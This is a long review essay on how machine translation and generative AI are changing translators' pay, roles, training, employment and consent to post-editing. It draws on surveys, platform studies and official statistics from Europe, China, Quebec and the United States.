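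The Swiss rates from Girletti and Lefer's survey help to separate the two explanations. Direct clients paid about the same for post-editing as for revising a human translation, so they evidently did not regard post-editing as less skilled work. Agencies paid much less than direct clients for post-editing, but also for ordinary translation, so the buyer's bargaining position probably explains much of the difference.

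*Love's labour's found?*, a study of job quality among freelance translators in the UK, also suggests that translators still use their skills. Its respondents were fairly positive about some aspects of how they used them, but reported more intense work, less autonomy and downward pressure on prices. Most still found their work fulfilling, which, according to the study, may hide how insecure the work has become. However, Sakamoto and colleagues found that people who post-edited more were less likely to feel that their job made good use of their skills.

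### What the Danish translators said

In October 2023 Flanagan and colleagues surveyed 79 members of the Danish association of certified translators. Almost all were self-employed, and most had been translating for 20 to 35 years. Just over half sometimes switched on machine translation in their translation software, but only 9 percent did so for every job, and 6 percent used generative AI.

Flanagan and colleagues did not measure satisfaction on a scale, so the evidence comes from open comments, which unhappy people may have been more likely to write. Several described a loss that more money wouldn't make up for. One avoided machine translation because it made their translations worse and because "my motivation lies in the creative part of the translation process". This translator expected post-editing to spread and did not expect to stay in the profession until retirement. Another called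 the shift towards revising machine output "really boring". A third kept machine translation turned off because they feared its suggestions would influence them, and doubted that it would save time.

Others objected mainly to the effect on prices. One wrote that clients and agencies used technology to push prices down "even more than the increased productivity justifies". Another said that technology made their day easier and was not a threat, but was sustainable only if it really saved time. Only 19 percent gave fear of being replaced as a reason for avoiding machine translation, while 40 percent of those who avoided the browser-based kind mentioned data security. These criticisms were mostly about how people use the tools, and they came from experienced translators who often had direct clients. Newer freelancers who depend on agencies might have answered differently.

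Both complaints can lead translators to leave, and the profession can lose skill this way even if no individual translator does. If experienced translators refuse post-editing and cheaper, less experienced people take it, as the translators in the Financial Times described, the average skill of those doing the work falls. The newspaper's account rests on interviews. Agencies could check it against their own records by comparing the experience of the freelancers who accept post-editing jobs with that of the people who used to translate the same clients' texts.

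## New roles and the way into the profession

Many translators who stop translating from scratch stay in the profession and take on related work, such as correcting machine translations, maintaining the glossaries that the machines use or advising clients on when to trust the output. Almost all of this work requires someone who can already translate well, and beginners used to learn that skill on the simple texts that machines now handle best.

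### The jobs around the machine draft

Post-editing is by far the largest of these jobs. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' jobs?"), a newspaper report by 樊 (2026), gives industry figures from a talk by Peng Tianyang, the head of a translation school in Beijing. Companies in China deliver about 40 percent of translation tasks as post-edited machine output and nearly 30 percent by technology alone. In Europe, post-editing made up 12 percent of the services clients requested from agencies in 2022 and 16 percent in 2023, according to ELIS Research's figures in Lesznyák. Belgian agencies pay about €0.06 a word for it, and Swiss agencies about CHF 50 an hour.

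A reviewer reads the finished translation against the original and corrects what the post-editor missed. Swiss freelancers charge direct clients about as much per hour for review as for post-editing. Some companies are automating review too. For *Does GenAI reliance undermine translators’ roles and identities?*, Mao and Zheng (2026) interviewed a manager in video game localisation (adapting games for other countries) who had set up an AI pipeline to draft, review and revise translations.

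A terminologist chooses the terms a client's translations will use, such as *manette* rather than *levier* in a manual, and records them in the client's glossary. Terminologists may now also spend much of the day on data work, removing wrong or outdated translations from the memory before software copies them into new drafts. Peng said that clients increasingly expect an agency to build collections of texts as part of its service. A staff translator may be able to move into data work, as Bowker and Rodrigues note, but a freelancer would first have to find a client willing to pay for it. None of the 186 people who gave their professional category in the Quebec survey was a certified terminologist, though the questionnaire was mainly about translation.

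AI developers also need linguists to score machine translations, mark their errors, or write better versions for a model to learn from. The professionals who judged WMT's contest entries and the post-editors whose corrections make up *LangMark* did this kind of work. It tends to be temporary because it ends when the data set is finished, and training on that data may mean the next model's translations need less correction.

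Other translators do what the trade calls transcreation, adapting advertising so that it has the same effect in another country, even if few of the original words survive. Payment by the word makes no sense for this, because a five-word slogan that takes a day to get right would earn 60 cents at $0.12 a word. Demand for this kind of work may have grown. Standard human translation fell from 41 percent of the services clients asked agencies for in 2021 to 31 percent in 2022. Lesznyák reports that technical writing, global marketing, and voice and multimedia work made up the difference, rather than post-editing. These figures are shares of agencies' business before ChatGPT had any effect, so they are weak evidence of how many people such work employs now.

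A few translators advise organisations on when machine output is safe to use. A consultant might tell a manufacturer to use raw machine translation for internal emails, pay for a full check of the safety warnings, and keep unpublished designs out of public chatbots. Bowker and Rodrigues think translators are well equipped to teach the public about machine translation. Some members of the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), a British professional body, see opportunities in "language governance roles", according to CIOL's *The landscape for linguists in 2026* (2026). But translators may often have to explain the risks without pay to win a job.

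Apart from post-editing and reviewing, these jobs are probably few, because the amount of work hardly grows with the number of words translated. A manufacturer with fifty manuals needs only one French glossary and one set of instructions for the model, but someone has to check all fifty manuals. About 18 percent of the translators Mao and Zheng interviewed had redefined themselves as AI engineers, transcreators or project managers. The change isn't always a promotion, and managers at one state-owned company had given the translators secretarial duties.

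### Translators who adopt AI by choice

Mao and Zheng studied how choosing for themselves to use generative AI, such as ChatGPT, affects translators' roles and their sense of their profession. In spring 2025 they interviewed 41 translators, 39 Chinese and two British, and then surveyed 268 who used AI, most of whom worked between English and Chinese. More than four in five used it to draft translations, and fewer than half used it to get feedback on human translations.

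Of the 41 interviewees, 26 said that AI had hardly changed their professional identity, often because they used it only for routine work. Ten felt that AI had eroded their identity, since fluent machine output left less use for their own skill. The other five thought that skill with AI was now central to being a professional. The interviewees also chose phrases to describe their role before and after adopting AI. "Cross-cultural mediators" was a common choice for before. For after, some chose "gatekeepers" or "word surgeons", while beginners were more likely to choose phrases like "brick carriers" or "word babysitters".

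Translators who felt secure in their identity could still face worse terms. Just over half of the interviewees, 21 people, reported lower rates, tighter deadlines and less work, so at least six of them must have been among the 26 whose identity had hardly changed. One translator earned less after a client asked whether they had used AI.

The survey measured complaints of lower job satisfaction, less recognition of one's skills and lower social status. People who used AI for complex work, such as creative tasks, were more likely to see it as a collaborator than as an assistant, and those who saw it as a collaborator were less satisfied. People who used it for simple tasks were slightly more satisfied.

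Mao and Zheng also looked for factors that made these effects stronger or weaker. Respondents rated their own AI literacy, meaning how well they understood, used and checked these tools and avoided their risks. Among those with higher ratings, complex use was less strongly linked to all three complaints. Experienced translators felt their status less threatened when AI reduced their workload, but more threatened when it seemed to add value to the translation itself.

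These effects are small. If one translator's AI literacy was a standard deviation higher than another's, the model predicted dissatisfaction only a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The model explained 8.5 percent of the variation in dissatisfaction, 4.1 percent in recognition and 1.6 percent in status. Several of the results, including two of the three moderating effects of literacy, are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. Most of translators' dissatisfaction must therefore have other causes, and the interviews suggest that clients' attitudes and the trade's long-standing low status matter more than how a translator uses AI.

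It is also unclear whether low literacy causes dissatisfaction or the reverse, since people who dislike these tools have little reason to become good at them. Dissatisfaction was highest among moderate users of AI, which Mao and Zheng interpret as a stage on the way to adapting. But they questioned each person only once, and the heaviest users may have liked the tools from the start. The analysis also left out 84 respondents who did not use AI. Those who remained were 36 years old on average, compared with 54 in Sakamoto and colleagues' UK survey.

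### Staying or leaving in Quebec

Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed a more experienced group. In November 2025 they invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional order of translators, terminologists and interpreters. They received 175 completed questionnaires and also used the partial ones. Among respondents who reported their years of experience, nearly half had worked for more than 20 years, and only four people had worked for two years or less. Mixed feelings about AI were the most common response, at 44 percent.

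Respondents generally said their work had shifted towards post-editing, and many believed they had lost work or clients because of AI tools. Asked whether AI had made them consider leaving the profession, 58 of 197 people said yes, 104 said no and 35 were undecided. In the UK survey, two thirds expected to stay for at least five more years, but that was a different question. In France in 2022, before ChatGPT, 9 percent were considering a change of career. Translators worried about AI may have been more likely to answer a long questionnaire about it.

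The most common strategies for staying in the profession were to specialise and to get more training. Many translators were also adding services, such as editing or writing, or explaining the value of human translation to their clients, and fewer were working with other translators. Specialising makes sense because machines do best on general texts, but it is a big change in Quebec, where more than half of the respondents do general translation. In Belgium and Switzerland, nearly three quarters of the freelancers in Girletti and Lefer's survey already called themselves specialists. Canadian translation degrees are broad, and Bowker and Rodrigues found few formal courses that teach working translators a specialism.

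### The texts that beginners learned on

Trainees used to start on general or simple texts, such as product descriptions and basic manuals, while a more experienced translator corrected their work. As they got faster, they moved on to harder texts. Agencies and clients now send many of the simple texts to machines, and the work left for people requires either specialist knowledge or the judgement to check a fluent machine draft.

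An invented example shows why training a beginner used to pay for itself. An agency pays a beginner €120 to translate 2,000 simple words and an experienced colleague €50 an hour for two hours of corrections. The job costs €220, slightly less than the €240 an experienced translator would charge at €0.12 a word, and the beginner improves. Now the agency can have a machine draft the text and pay the colleague €150 for three hours of post-editing, so using the beginner costs €70 more. The agency might recover that money over several years, but by then the beginner may be freelancing for its competitors.

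Bowker and Rodrigues quote a *Science* essay by Ariel Rosenfeld, a university professor who was thinking of using AI instead of hiring a research assistant. Rosenfeld considered students invaluable in the long run, but wrote that "their value emerges slowly, whereas AI delivers immediate returns". A translation agency faces the same choice when deciding whether to take on a trainee, and its margins are much thinner.

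The Quebec survey gives an early sign that experienced translators are less willing to take on trainees. Bowker and Rodrigues asked how AI tools had affected people's willingness to supervise student placements, and 148 of the 196 who answered said the question did not apply to them. Among the other 48, 13 were no longer willing, 10 were less willing, 18 were as willing as before and 7 were more willing. So 23 of the 48 had become less willing, but with so few people the true share could easily be anywhere from about a third to three fifths, even if these 48 are typical of Quebec's supervisors. The answers also don't show why. Some may lack suitable texts, and others may have too little work of their own or feel uneasy about preparing someone for this career.

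A shortage of supervisors would matter a lot in Quebec, where a degree must include a work placement to qualify its graduates for the title of certified translator. Bowker and Rodrigues suggest using public subsidies more. One Canadian programme pays up to half of what it costs a company to employ a young person for 6 to 16 weeks. In the example above, half of the beginner's pay is €60, which would almost cover the agency's extra €70. Universities can also run simulated agencies in which students manage projects, translate and revise one another's work, but these take a lot of teachers' time.

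Translators in China describe the same problem. Huxiu's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026) ("Young translators' narrow road") draws on interviews with four current or former translators and interpreters. One of them, Pan Ting, began taking freelance work in 2019, when beginners earned 80 to 120 yuan per thousand characters. From 2024, agencies cut their rates several times and stopped paying for repeated words. Many also began sending out machine drafts to correct, which paid less for about as much work. Offers of 30 or 40 yuan are now common at the bottom of the market. Pan doubted that AI always worked but said clients used it as an argument for lower prices.

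Tianyi trained as an interpreter and remembered small forums, campus lectures and factory visits where organisers would accept a beginner. Clients now want five or ten years' experience, which beginners cannot get. Tianyi has taken a job in another field and interprets only occasionally.

Low pay for beginners is not new. Anna, who founded a translation company, started freelancing in the early 2010s at 70 yuan per thousand characters from English into Chinese, a low rate even then. Anna still earned more than 200,000 yuan that first year because there was plenty of translation and interpreting to do. Anna thinks AI can now do 95 percent of ordinary written translation.

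The article also blames the pandemic, foreign companies' withdrawal from China and the large number of language graduates. Anna said chances to practise were everywhere while the economy was growing. None of the four is starting out today, so they can't describe a beginner's position first-hand. But Peng's description of the market is consistent with theirs. Employers increasingly look for subject knowledge, several languages and higher degrees, and few people have all of these at the start of a career.

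### What trainees can do with a machine draft

Lesznyák followed 106 master's students in translation and interpreting at the University of Szeged in Hungary from 2020 to 2024. Some translated a text about bilingualism from scratch, and others post-edited a machine translation of it. Lesznyák counted errors at the beginning and end of their training. At the end, the students who translated from scratch made 8.30 errors on average, more than the 7.19 that post-editors made at the beginning. The post-editors also improved by the end.

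Teaching people to translate from scratch may still be worth the money, because it could also teach them to correct machine translations. The post-editors improved significantly although they took ordinary translation courses and had no specific training in post-editing. Lesznyák also found that students who could not decide whether a machine's sentence was acceptable did worse. More practice with machine output would probably help them, but so might translating more themselves, because it could teach them what a good translation looks like. If so, translating from scratch helps prepare beginners for the post-editing that agencies want, even though agencies no longer want to buy translations from scratch from them.

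Both groups made more errors with specialist terms at the end than at the beginning, and for the post-editors the increase was statistically significant. A colleague who analysed the same students' work on a legal text found that they often relied on poor online sources or looked nothing up. Lesznyák suggests that nobody had warned them about machine translation's weakness with terms. Terminology errors are still among the more common faults in machine drafts, so a beginner who accepts the machine's terms adds little.

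These results come from one university and one language pair, and the final round included only 13 translations from scratch and 17 post-edited texts. Lesznyák had no comparison group of language students outside translation, so some of the improvement may come from two more years of studying English. The machine draft dates from 2020, and a better one would probably widen the gap between the groups and leave the post-editors with fewer and harder-to-find errors to practise on.

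### Falling enrolment and the Monterey closure

Fewer people are also choosing to study translation, and AI is only one possible reason. Bowker and Rodrigues report falling enrolment in Canadian programmes, citing a news story from May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Language models are unlikely to have caused a decline that had already begun, though free online translation may have put some students off earlier. In the UK, CIOL says that falling numbers of language students at schools and universities threaten the supply of home-grown linguists, and that some university language departments are closing. The ATC, an association of British translation companies, has joined CIOL and the Institute of Translation and Interpreting in urging universities to protect their language courses. If fewer teenagers learn a foreign language well, fewer can train as translators, regardless of AI.

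The best-known closure is harder to attribute to AI than it seems. In August 2025 Middlebury College in Vermont announced that its graduate institute in Monterey, California, would end its in-person degrees by June 2027. 樊 writes that the school is known in China as the Harvard of translation, and that many people there concluded AI had caused the closure. The announcement by the college's president, Baucom, *Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*, does not mention AI. It describes 15 years of fluctuating enrolment, then a steep fall after the pandemic, in line with a national decline in residential graduate study. The institute accounted for $8.7 million of the college's $14.1 million deficit, according to The Middlebury Campus' *College to close MIIS by June 2027* (2025).

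Middlebury also made cuts outside translation, ending its online degrees in teaching English and in managing international education. Its online degree in localisation project management survived at first, but in April 2026 the college decided to wind that down too. AI may still have discouraged some applicants, since the steep fall in enrolment overlapped with the arrival of ChatGPT. But Baucom gave no enrolment figures for translation alone, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to AI.

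Soka University of America (2026) announced in August that it would take over the Monterey campus and continue selected degrees from autumn 2027. Its *Apply to the Monterey Institute* lists degrees in translation and localisation management and in translation and interpreting between Chinese and English. For Spanish, the institute offers a degree in interpreting only. Full-time tuition will be $22,500 a semester, although more than 95 percent of admitted students receive a scholarship. A graduate who paid full price and then did post-editing at $0.06 a word would have to correct 375,000 words to earn back one semester's tuition.

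## Whether there is less work for translators

Whether new graduates find work depends partly on how much translation people still pay for. Less work can mean fewer translators with jobs, fewer commissions, a lower price for each commission or fewer hours spent on it, and these don't always fall together. For example, an agency might cut a translator's rate from $0.12 to $0.06 a word for post-editing, while the machine drafts raise the translator's speed from 400 to 600 words an hour. With 40,000 words a month, the translator still has a job and the same number of words, but works 67 hours instead of 100 and earns $2,400 instead of $4,800.

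Official statistics would not show this change because they count people. Studies of online platforms measure commissions and earnings, and industry surveys mostly ask whether business is getting better or worse. Figures on hours are the hardest to find.

### Google Translate and local jobs in the United States

The best-known study of translators' jobs covers the years before language models. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two researchers at the University of Oxford, studied translators' employment in 695 local labour markets across the United States after Google released Translate as a mobile app in 2010. In an essay for the German foundation Convoco, Frey writes that areas with more interest in Google Translate had fewer jobs for translators and interpreters. He estimates that about 28,000 more jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023.

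Areas differ in many ways besides their use of Google Translate. An area with many new immigrants might use it more and also need more interpreters, which would hide a loss of jobs. An area full of technology firms might adopt it early and also send its translation work abroad early, which would exaggerate the loss. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the software but has no other influence on translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the calculation where no effect should appear. Both supported the original result, although no test can prove that an instrument has no other influence.

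Written translation can also easily be done for clients in other areas. If a company in Ohio replaces a freelancer in Oregon with free software, Oregon loses the work although the software is used in Ohio. This probably makes the measured effect too small. But some of the work that one area lost may have moved to another, in which case adding up local losses gives too high a national total. The total of 28,000 is large, more than a third of the jobs that the government counted in 2023.

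Llanos-Paredes and Frey also found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for skills in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German in other occupations. Demand fell less in IT and engineering. This matters to translators who want to leave the profession, because jobs that require a second language are an obvious alternative.

### Freelance platforms after ChatGPT

Online freelance platforms record every job, so a change shows up there within months. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, followed translators on a large platform from May to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and from January to October 2023. They compared them with construction designers, whose field ChatGPT had hardly touched. They paired each translator with a designer of similar experience, ratings, prices and past workload, which left 2,276 people. They subtracted the change in the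 designers' work from the change in the translators' so that a general slump on the platform would not be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT.

By this measure, translators took on 9.0 percent fewer translation jobs and earned 29.7 percent less from them. The two groups had followed similar paths before the release. The gap in the number of jobs widened after March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, though Qiao and colleagues suggest that clients also needed time to decide whether they could do without a translator. Over the same period, web developers on the platform took on 6.4 percent more jobs.

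The direction of these results is much more certain than their size. In the full sample, translators had a translation job in only about one month in five and averaged $112 a month from such work. Qiao and colleagues analysed the logarithms of jobs and earnings. Zero has no logarithm, so they must have adjusted the months without work, and with so many of those months, the percentages depend heavily on the adjustment. The 29.7 percent figure mostly reflects whether people found any work in a month, so it isn't an estimate of a typical translator's income loss. The loss of jobs could well be larger than 9 percent.

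Experienced translators also seemed more likely than newer ones to leave the platform. Qiao and colleagues found this surprising, but experienced translators may have had better options elsewhere. People told the Financial Times much the same about post-editing.

Other studies of platforms also found a decline. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises work by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that freelancers in writing-related services had 2 percent fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT's release and earned 5 percent less. This category includes more than translation, so the loss among translators could be bigger.

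*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) points out that freelancers who leave a bad market could protect those who stay. This doesn't seem to have protected them fully. In a 2023 study that the review describes, writing and translation jobs and active freelancers both declined in number, but jobs declined faster, so more people competed for each one.

The biggest fall appears in the Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index. The Financial Times, using the index, reports that the number of new translation projects advertised on major online marketplaces dropped by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The count has no comparison group, so the drop includes any general decline in online freelancing.

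It is unclear how far these results apply to the rest of the trade. Few of the translators in the study by Qiao and colleagues could have lived on what they earned there, and a client who hires a stranger online for a small job can switch to a chatbot immediately. A manufacturer with an agency contract, a glossary and legal liability for its manuals will probably take longer. The measurements also stop in 2023 or 2024, and translation models have improved a lot since then.

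### Official figures in the United States

The US government counted 68,200 jobs for interpreters and translators in 2016 and expected 80,300 by 2026, according to Slator. The count rose to 78,300 in 2023. It then fell to 75,300 in 2024, according to the national figures in O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*, and to 73,900 in 2025.

Most of the recent fall was among the self-employed. They made up 32 percent of the total in 2023, as Slator reported, and 28 percent in 2025. Applying these shares to the totals gives these approximate numbers.

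| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 53,200 | 53,200 | 0 |
| Self-employed | 25,100 | 20,700 | −4,400 |
| All | 78,300 | 73,900 | −4,400 |

Because the shares are rounded to whole percentages, the fall in self-employment could be from about 3,600 to 5,100. The government estimates self-employment from a general household survey that reaches few people in such a small occupation, and it may revise its figures between editions. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if clients and agencies cut freelance work first. The fall also excludes translators who are still self-employed but have less work.

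The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects 75,400 jobs in 2035, 2 percent more than in 2025 but fewer than in 2023. The bureau expects about 6,000 openings a year, nearly all of them to replace people who retire or change occupation.

These projections are a poor guide to written translation because they also count interpreters. The total would not change if translators lost as many jobs as interpreters gained. The Bureau expects demand to come from a diverse population, military and security needs, and especially video calls that require American Sign Language. It also says that computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases, which already looks doubtful for ordinary commercial texts in major languages.

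The Financial Times found that interpreters and translators' share of US employment, excluding the self-employed, is almost 20 percent below its peak. A share can shrink just because other occupations grow, but the newspaper says that the number of translators has also fallen markedly over five years. That fall is hard to reconcile with the steady number of employees in the table, unless most of it came before 2023.

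Translators' pay has also slipped relative to other workers' pay. According to government figures, the median interpreter or translator with an employer earned $46,120 in 2016, 25 percent more than the median American worker, and $60,170 in 2025, 18 percent more. The Financial Times finds translators' typical wages below the average for the whole economy. The two comparisons probably differ because very high salaries elsewhere pull that average well above the median.

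### What European freelancers and agencies report

The translation trade's own annual survey gives more detail about it than any official statistics in Europe. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) collected answers from 654 freelancers and 179 agencies, along with universities, students and translation departments. Half of the agencies said their revenue fell in 2024, by 19 percent on average, and 18 percent said it rose, by 16 percent on average. If revenue at the others did not change, agencies lost between 6 and 7 percent of their revenue on average. Some 39 percent of agencies had cut staff, and 11 percent had added staff.

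Freelancers rated the change in their activity on a scale from −2 (strong decrease) to +2 (strong increase). The result was −0.31, which indicates a decrease but not its size. They also reported lower prices and expected prices to keep falling in 2025. They expected slightly fewer people to offer translation in their own country but much more competition, which makes sense only if work shrinks faster than the workforce.

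Translators' prices seem to have fallen at least as much as agencies' prices. Agencies complained of lower profitability, but their gross margin on translation, the share of a client's payment left after direct costs, stayed at 38 percent. Because clients were paying less, those direct costs must have fallen in proportion.

ELIS Research warns that its data are opinions, influenced by the mood of the market, and mainly represent small firms and freelancers. Revenue was below €5 million at 88 percent of the agencies, and nearly a quarter of the freelancers came from France. Larger companies had flat sales in 2024, and those that specialise in voice work, such as interpreting and dubbing, were reportedly thriving. *Europe's Language Services in Decline* (Volkova, 2025), an article for a company-data provider, also describes falling revenue and employment in European translation and interpreting.

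Bowker and Rodrigues cite the 2026 survey for reports of a shrinking volume of work. The survey also found growth in entertainment, arts and culture.

### Who answers, and who has already left

Surveys like these are open to anyone who hears about them. For the 2026 edition, the European Commission's Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation invited language professionals to share their "expectations and concerns" online. People with concerns have the most reason to respond, which would make the results too negative. Bowker and Rodrigues suspect that every recent survey of translators, including their own, has this bias, because freelancers are especially exposed to AI and may be especially keen to respond.

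But these surveys, like those on pay, miss people who have stopped translating, so they understate any loss of work. For example, if 100 freelancers each work 30 hours a week, they work 3,000 hours in total. If the work then falls by a fifth, to 2,400 hours, and 20 of them stop translating, the other 80 still have 30 hours each, and a survey of those 80 would find no change.

Nobody knows which of these errors is larger, but the second may be growing. In the 2025 survey, more than half of freelancers doubted that freelancing was sustainable, and 23 percent were considering ending their freelance careers, compared with the 29 percent in Quebec who thought of leaving the profession because of AI. The newest freelancers had been confident a year earlier but had completely lost that confidence. The survey also reaches very few people under 30, so it would miss most beginners who give up.

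The platform studies account better than surveys for translators who stop earning, because Qiao and colleagues kept people in the data for months in which they earned nothing. Surveys could also track these translators by contacting last year's respondents again and asking those who have left the profession when and why they left.

Early surveys about AI often measured fear. Frey cites a 2024 survey in which more than 75 percent of translators expected generative AI to reduce their incomes. The survey is a useful record of the mood a year or so after ChatGPT appeared, but it doesn't measure lost work, and the models the translators had in mind are now old.

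### Falling output in China

The value of the Chinese translation industry's output fell in 2025, according to an industry report that Peng Tianyang quoted in the talk 樊 covered. Peng thought people should not be too pessimistic about this, because many technology companies now sell AI translation and the official count leaves that business out.

If the statisticians included companies that sell machine translation, they might well find that the industry has grown. Translators would gain little from that growth, because the added revenue belongs to those companies. The narrower figure, which excludes them, is arguably closer to what translators want to know, although it still includes agencies' sales of post-editing and machine-only work.

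The same report counts about 6.87 million people working in translation, 0.9 percent more than a year earlier. Total output fell, so average output per person must have fallen too, which could mean lower prices, fewer commissions or both. The number of people is more than 90 times the American figure, so it must include many for whom translation is only part of a job. Someone who lost half of their translation work would probably still be counted.

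Clients' answers in the report don't suggest that they have abandoned human translators. While 52.4 percent wanted AI translation, 60 percent named written translation as a main need and 73 percent named in-person interpreting. But these percentages show how many clients want each service, not how much of it they buy. A client who still needs a translator for contracts may have stopped paying one for everything else.

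### Whether cheaper translation creates more work

Cheaper translation could also increase the demand for translators. At $0.12 a word, a small firm might translate only its contracts. If the price halves, it might also translate its website, manuals and customer reviews, and some of that work would go to people. Frey argues more broadly that language barriers hinder international trade about as much as tariffs and other formal restrictions do, so removing them could help a small business in Nairobi or Dhaka sell services abroad. More trade means more text to translate, but Frey doesn't measure how much of that text people are paid to translate.

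In Merali's experiment, language models cut translators' time by 31 percent, and companies in China deliver nearly 30 percent of translation tasks without any human work. If both figures applied to a whole market, texts that once took translators 100 hours would take 100 × 0.69 × 0.70, or about 48 hours. The market would then have to translate about twice as many words to keep translators as busy as before. The increase needed may be smaller, because part of that 30 percent is probably text that nobody would have paid to translate otherwise. But better models would make it larger, and keeping the same hours would not restore the old hourly pay.

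Employment of American interpreters and translators grew by 15 percent between 2016 and 2023, while neural machine translation was spreading. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), a press release from a company that analyses job advertisements, said that translation apps had not reduced the number of postings for language professionals. The underlying OECD paper, *Not lost in translation*, used online vacancies in ten countries from 2015 to 2019, so its data ended three years before ChatGPT. In June 2024, an article carried by Michigan Public (2024) said that the "great AI massacre" of translators' jobs had still not arrived. Demand apparently grew fast enough to offset the effect of the tools of that period, although Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that it would have grown faster without them.

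Frey also writes that the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That is growth of about 10 percent, while consumer prices rose by about 18 percent. The figures probably cover much more than American translation, since they would otherwise mean roughly half a million dollars for each interpreter and translator in the country.

More recent signs of growth are mostly expectations. The market researcher Nimdzi reports that most language companies expect higher revenue in 2026. But respondents to the European survey have repeatedly expected better years than they got, and a company can also raise its revenue by selling AI tools or training data. Some employers are hiring. In October 2026 the EU institutions were looking for new English translators, particularly from Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *‘The focus is finding people from Ireland’*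 (2026), although few Irish secondary school students take two or more foreign languages. Canada's federal Translation Bureau, by contrast, plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030.

Qiao and colleagues have a theory in which AI can help freelancers at first and harm them later. In their model, AI lowers a freelancer's costs because the work takes less time, but it also reduces the work clients will pay for, because some can manage without a freelancer. In a simple version, a freelancer's profit depends on the gap between the highest price a client would pay and the cost of doing the work. If AI cuts the cost from 6 cents a word to 4 and the highest price from 12 cents to 11, the gap widens from 6 cents to 7 and freelancers benefit. If a better model then cuts the cost to 3 cents and the highest price to 8, the gap narrows to 5. They call the point where gains turn to losses the inflection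 point, and their model implies that once an occupation has passed it, further improvements in AI only do more harm.

Their evidence suggests that translation had passed that point by 2023. They tested the idea on 13 kinds of freelance work by comparing the effects of the original ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some kinds went from gains to losses, and none went the other way. This test is weak support for a claim about the long run, because the two releases were less than four months apart, which gave clients too little time to get new budgets and find new things to translate. Five years of platform data would provide a better test. If the optimists are right, the number of paid translation jobs should recover as prices fall, but neither the platform data nor the official American count shows a recovery so far.

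## How tools reach translators without their agreement

A freelancer who can turn down a job correcting a machine draft when work is plentiful may take it when work is scarce, and the agency can then say that the translator agreed. Whether the translator really agreed depends on what they knew beforehand and what they would have lost by refusing.

### What agreement would involve

Translators can agree to post-edit only if they know before accepting the job that a machine wrote the draft, and can refuse without losing other work. They also need a say in the price and a clear statement of which errors they will be responsible for.

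A translator can end up correcting machine output without having agreed to it. For example, a freelancer might accept a "revision" job at the usual rate, expecting to check a colleague's translation, then open the file and find a chatbot's draft. The French translators' society, the SFT, objected to this practice in its *Prise de position de la Société française des traducteurs sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024). It complained that buyers present machine translation as human translation with some technical help, although the two take different amounts of time to correct. It wants anyone who hires a translator to correct machine output to say so.

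Freelancers are free to refuse post-editing only if their other work continues afterwards. An agency doesn't have to force anyone to post-edit if it can stop offering work to those who refuse.

The SFT argues that translators alone should set the fee, the time and the level of quality. This goes beyond requiring the translator's agreement, because the client would have no say. It would be enough for the translator to see a sample of the draft before the two sides agree on a price.

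Liability matters most when the agency has published some segments unread, as in the manual where the freelancer never saw 300 of the 700 segments. A fair contract would make the freelancer liable only for the 400 they saw. But many translators don't have basic terms in writing. In the SFT's *Rapport de l'enquête 2022 sur les pratiques professionnelles en traduction* (2022), only 37 percent of 1,204 respondents always received a purchase order, and 44 percent had professional liability insurance.

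### Four ways a tool arrives

A client can run the text through a chatbot before contacting anyone, then send the translation to an agency or freelancer to check. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from ELIS Research's 2025 survey that post-editing jobs often start this way. Clients' insistence on AI tools was also a recurring experience among the Quebec translators whom Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed. The agency may have as little choice as the freelancer, since the client has already chosen and used the tool.

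Louise Rogers Lalaurie, who translates from French, described a job of this kind in The Bookseller's *Translators voice concern over S&S-owned publisher's 'disastrous decision'*. An art-world client had given a non-fiction book to a publisher outside the UK and got back an AI translation that was often incomprehensible. Correcting it added about three weeks and at least a couple of thousand euros to the project. Lalaurie believes any good translator would charge by the hour for such work. At a fixed price per word, the translator would not have been paid for the extra three weeks.

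Agencies can impose a tool by requiring freelancers to work on the agency's platform. The agency then decides which system writes the drafts, and these are already in place when the translator logs in. The Danish translator who kept machine translation turned off, for fear that its suggestions would influence them, could not do that on a platform where only the agency controls the setting.

An employer can also push translators into using AI by raising output targets. Suppose an in-house translator who used to finish 2,500 words a day must now finish 4,000. Nobody has ordered them to use a machine draft, but they can't reach the target without one. In the public sector, Canada's Translation Bureau has introduced its own AI tool.

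Literary translators usually sign a new contract for each book, so publishers can easily change the terms. When the Society of Authors surveyed its members in the UK in January 2024, 8 percent of translators said they had used generative AI because a publisher or other commissioner asked them to, according to Book Business' *Survey finds generative AI proving major threat to the work of translators*.

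### Interviews with 19 translators

Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed 19 professional translators over Zoom in January and February 2026, for about 45 minutes each. Together they covered 11 languages and 11 fields, including law, medicine, advertising and fiction. Three researchers separately labelled the themes in the interviews, merged their labels into a list of 63, and grouped these into broader findings.

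The interviewees were recruited through the first author's contacts, referrals and social media posts. This convenience sample leans towards people with links to universities. It can show how pressure to use AI works, but not how common it is.

The researchers sorted the translators into three profiles. Seven "Traditionals" had academic or other conventional training, preferred dictionaries and their own knowledge, and worked more directly with clients. Eight "Operationalists" usually worked with other translators or for an agency or company, often using only the tools it gave them. Four "Free Agents" worked for themselves and chose their own tools.

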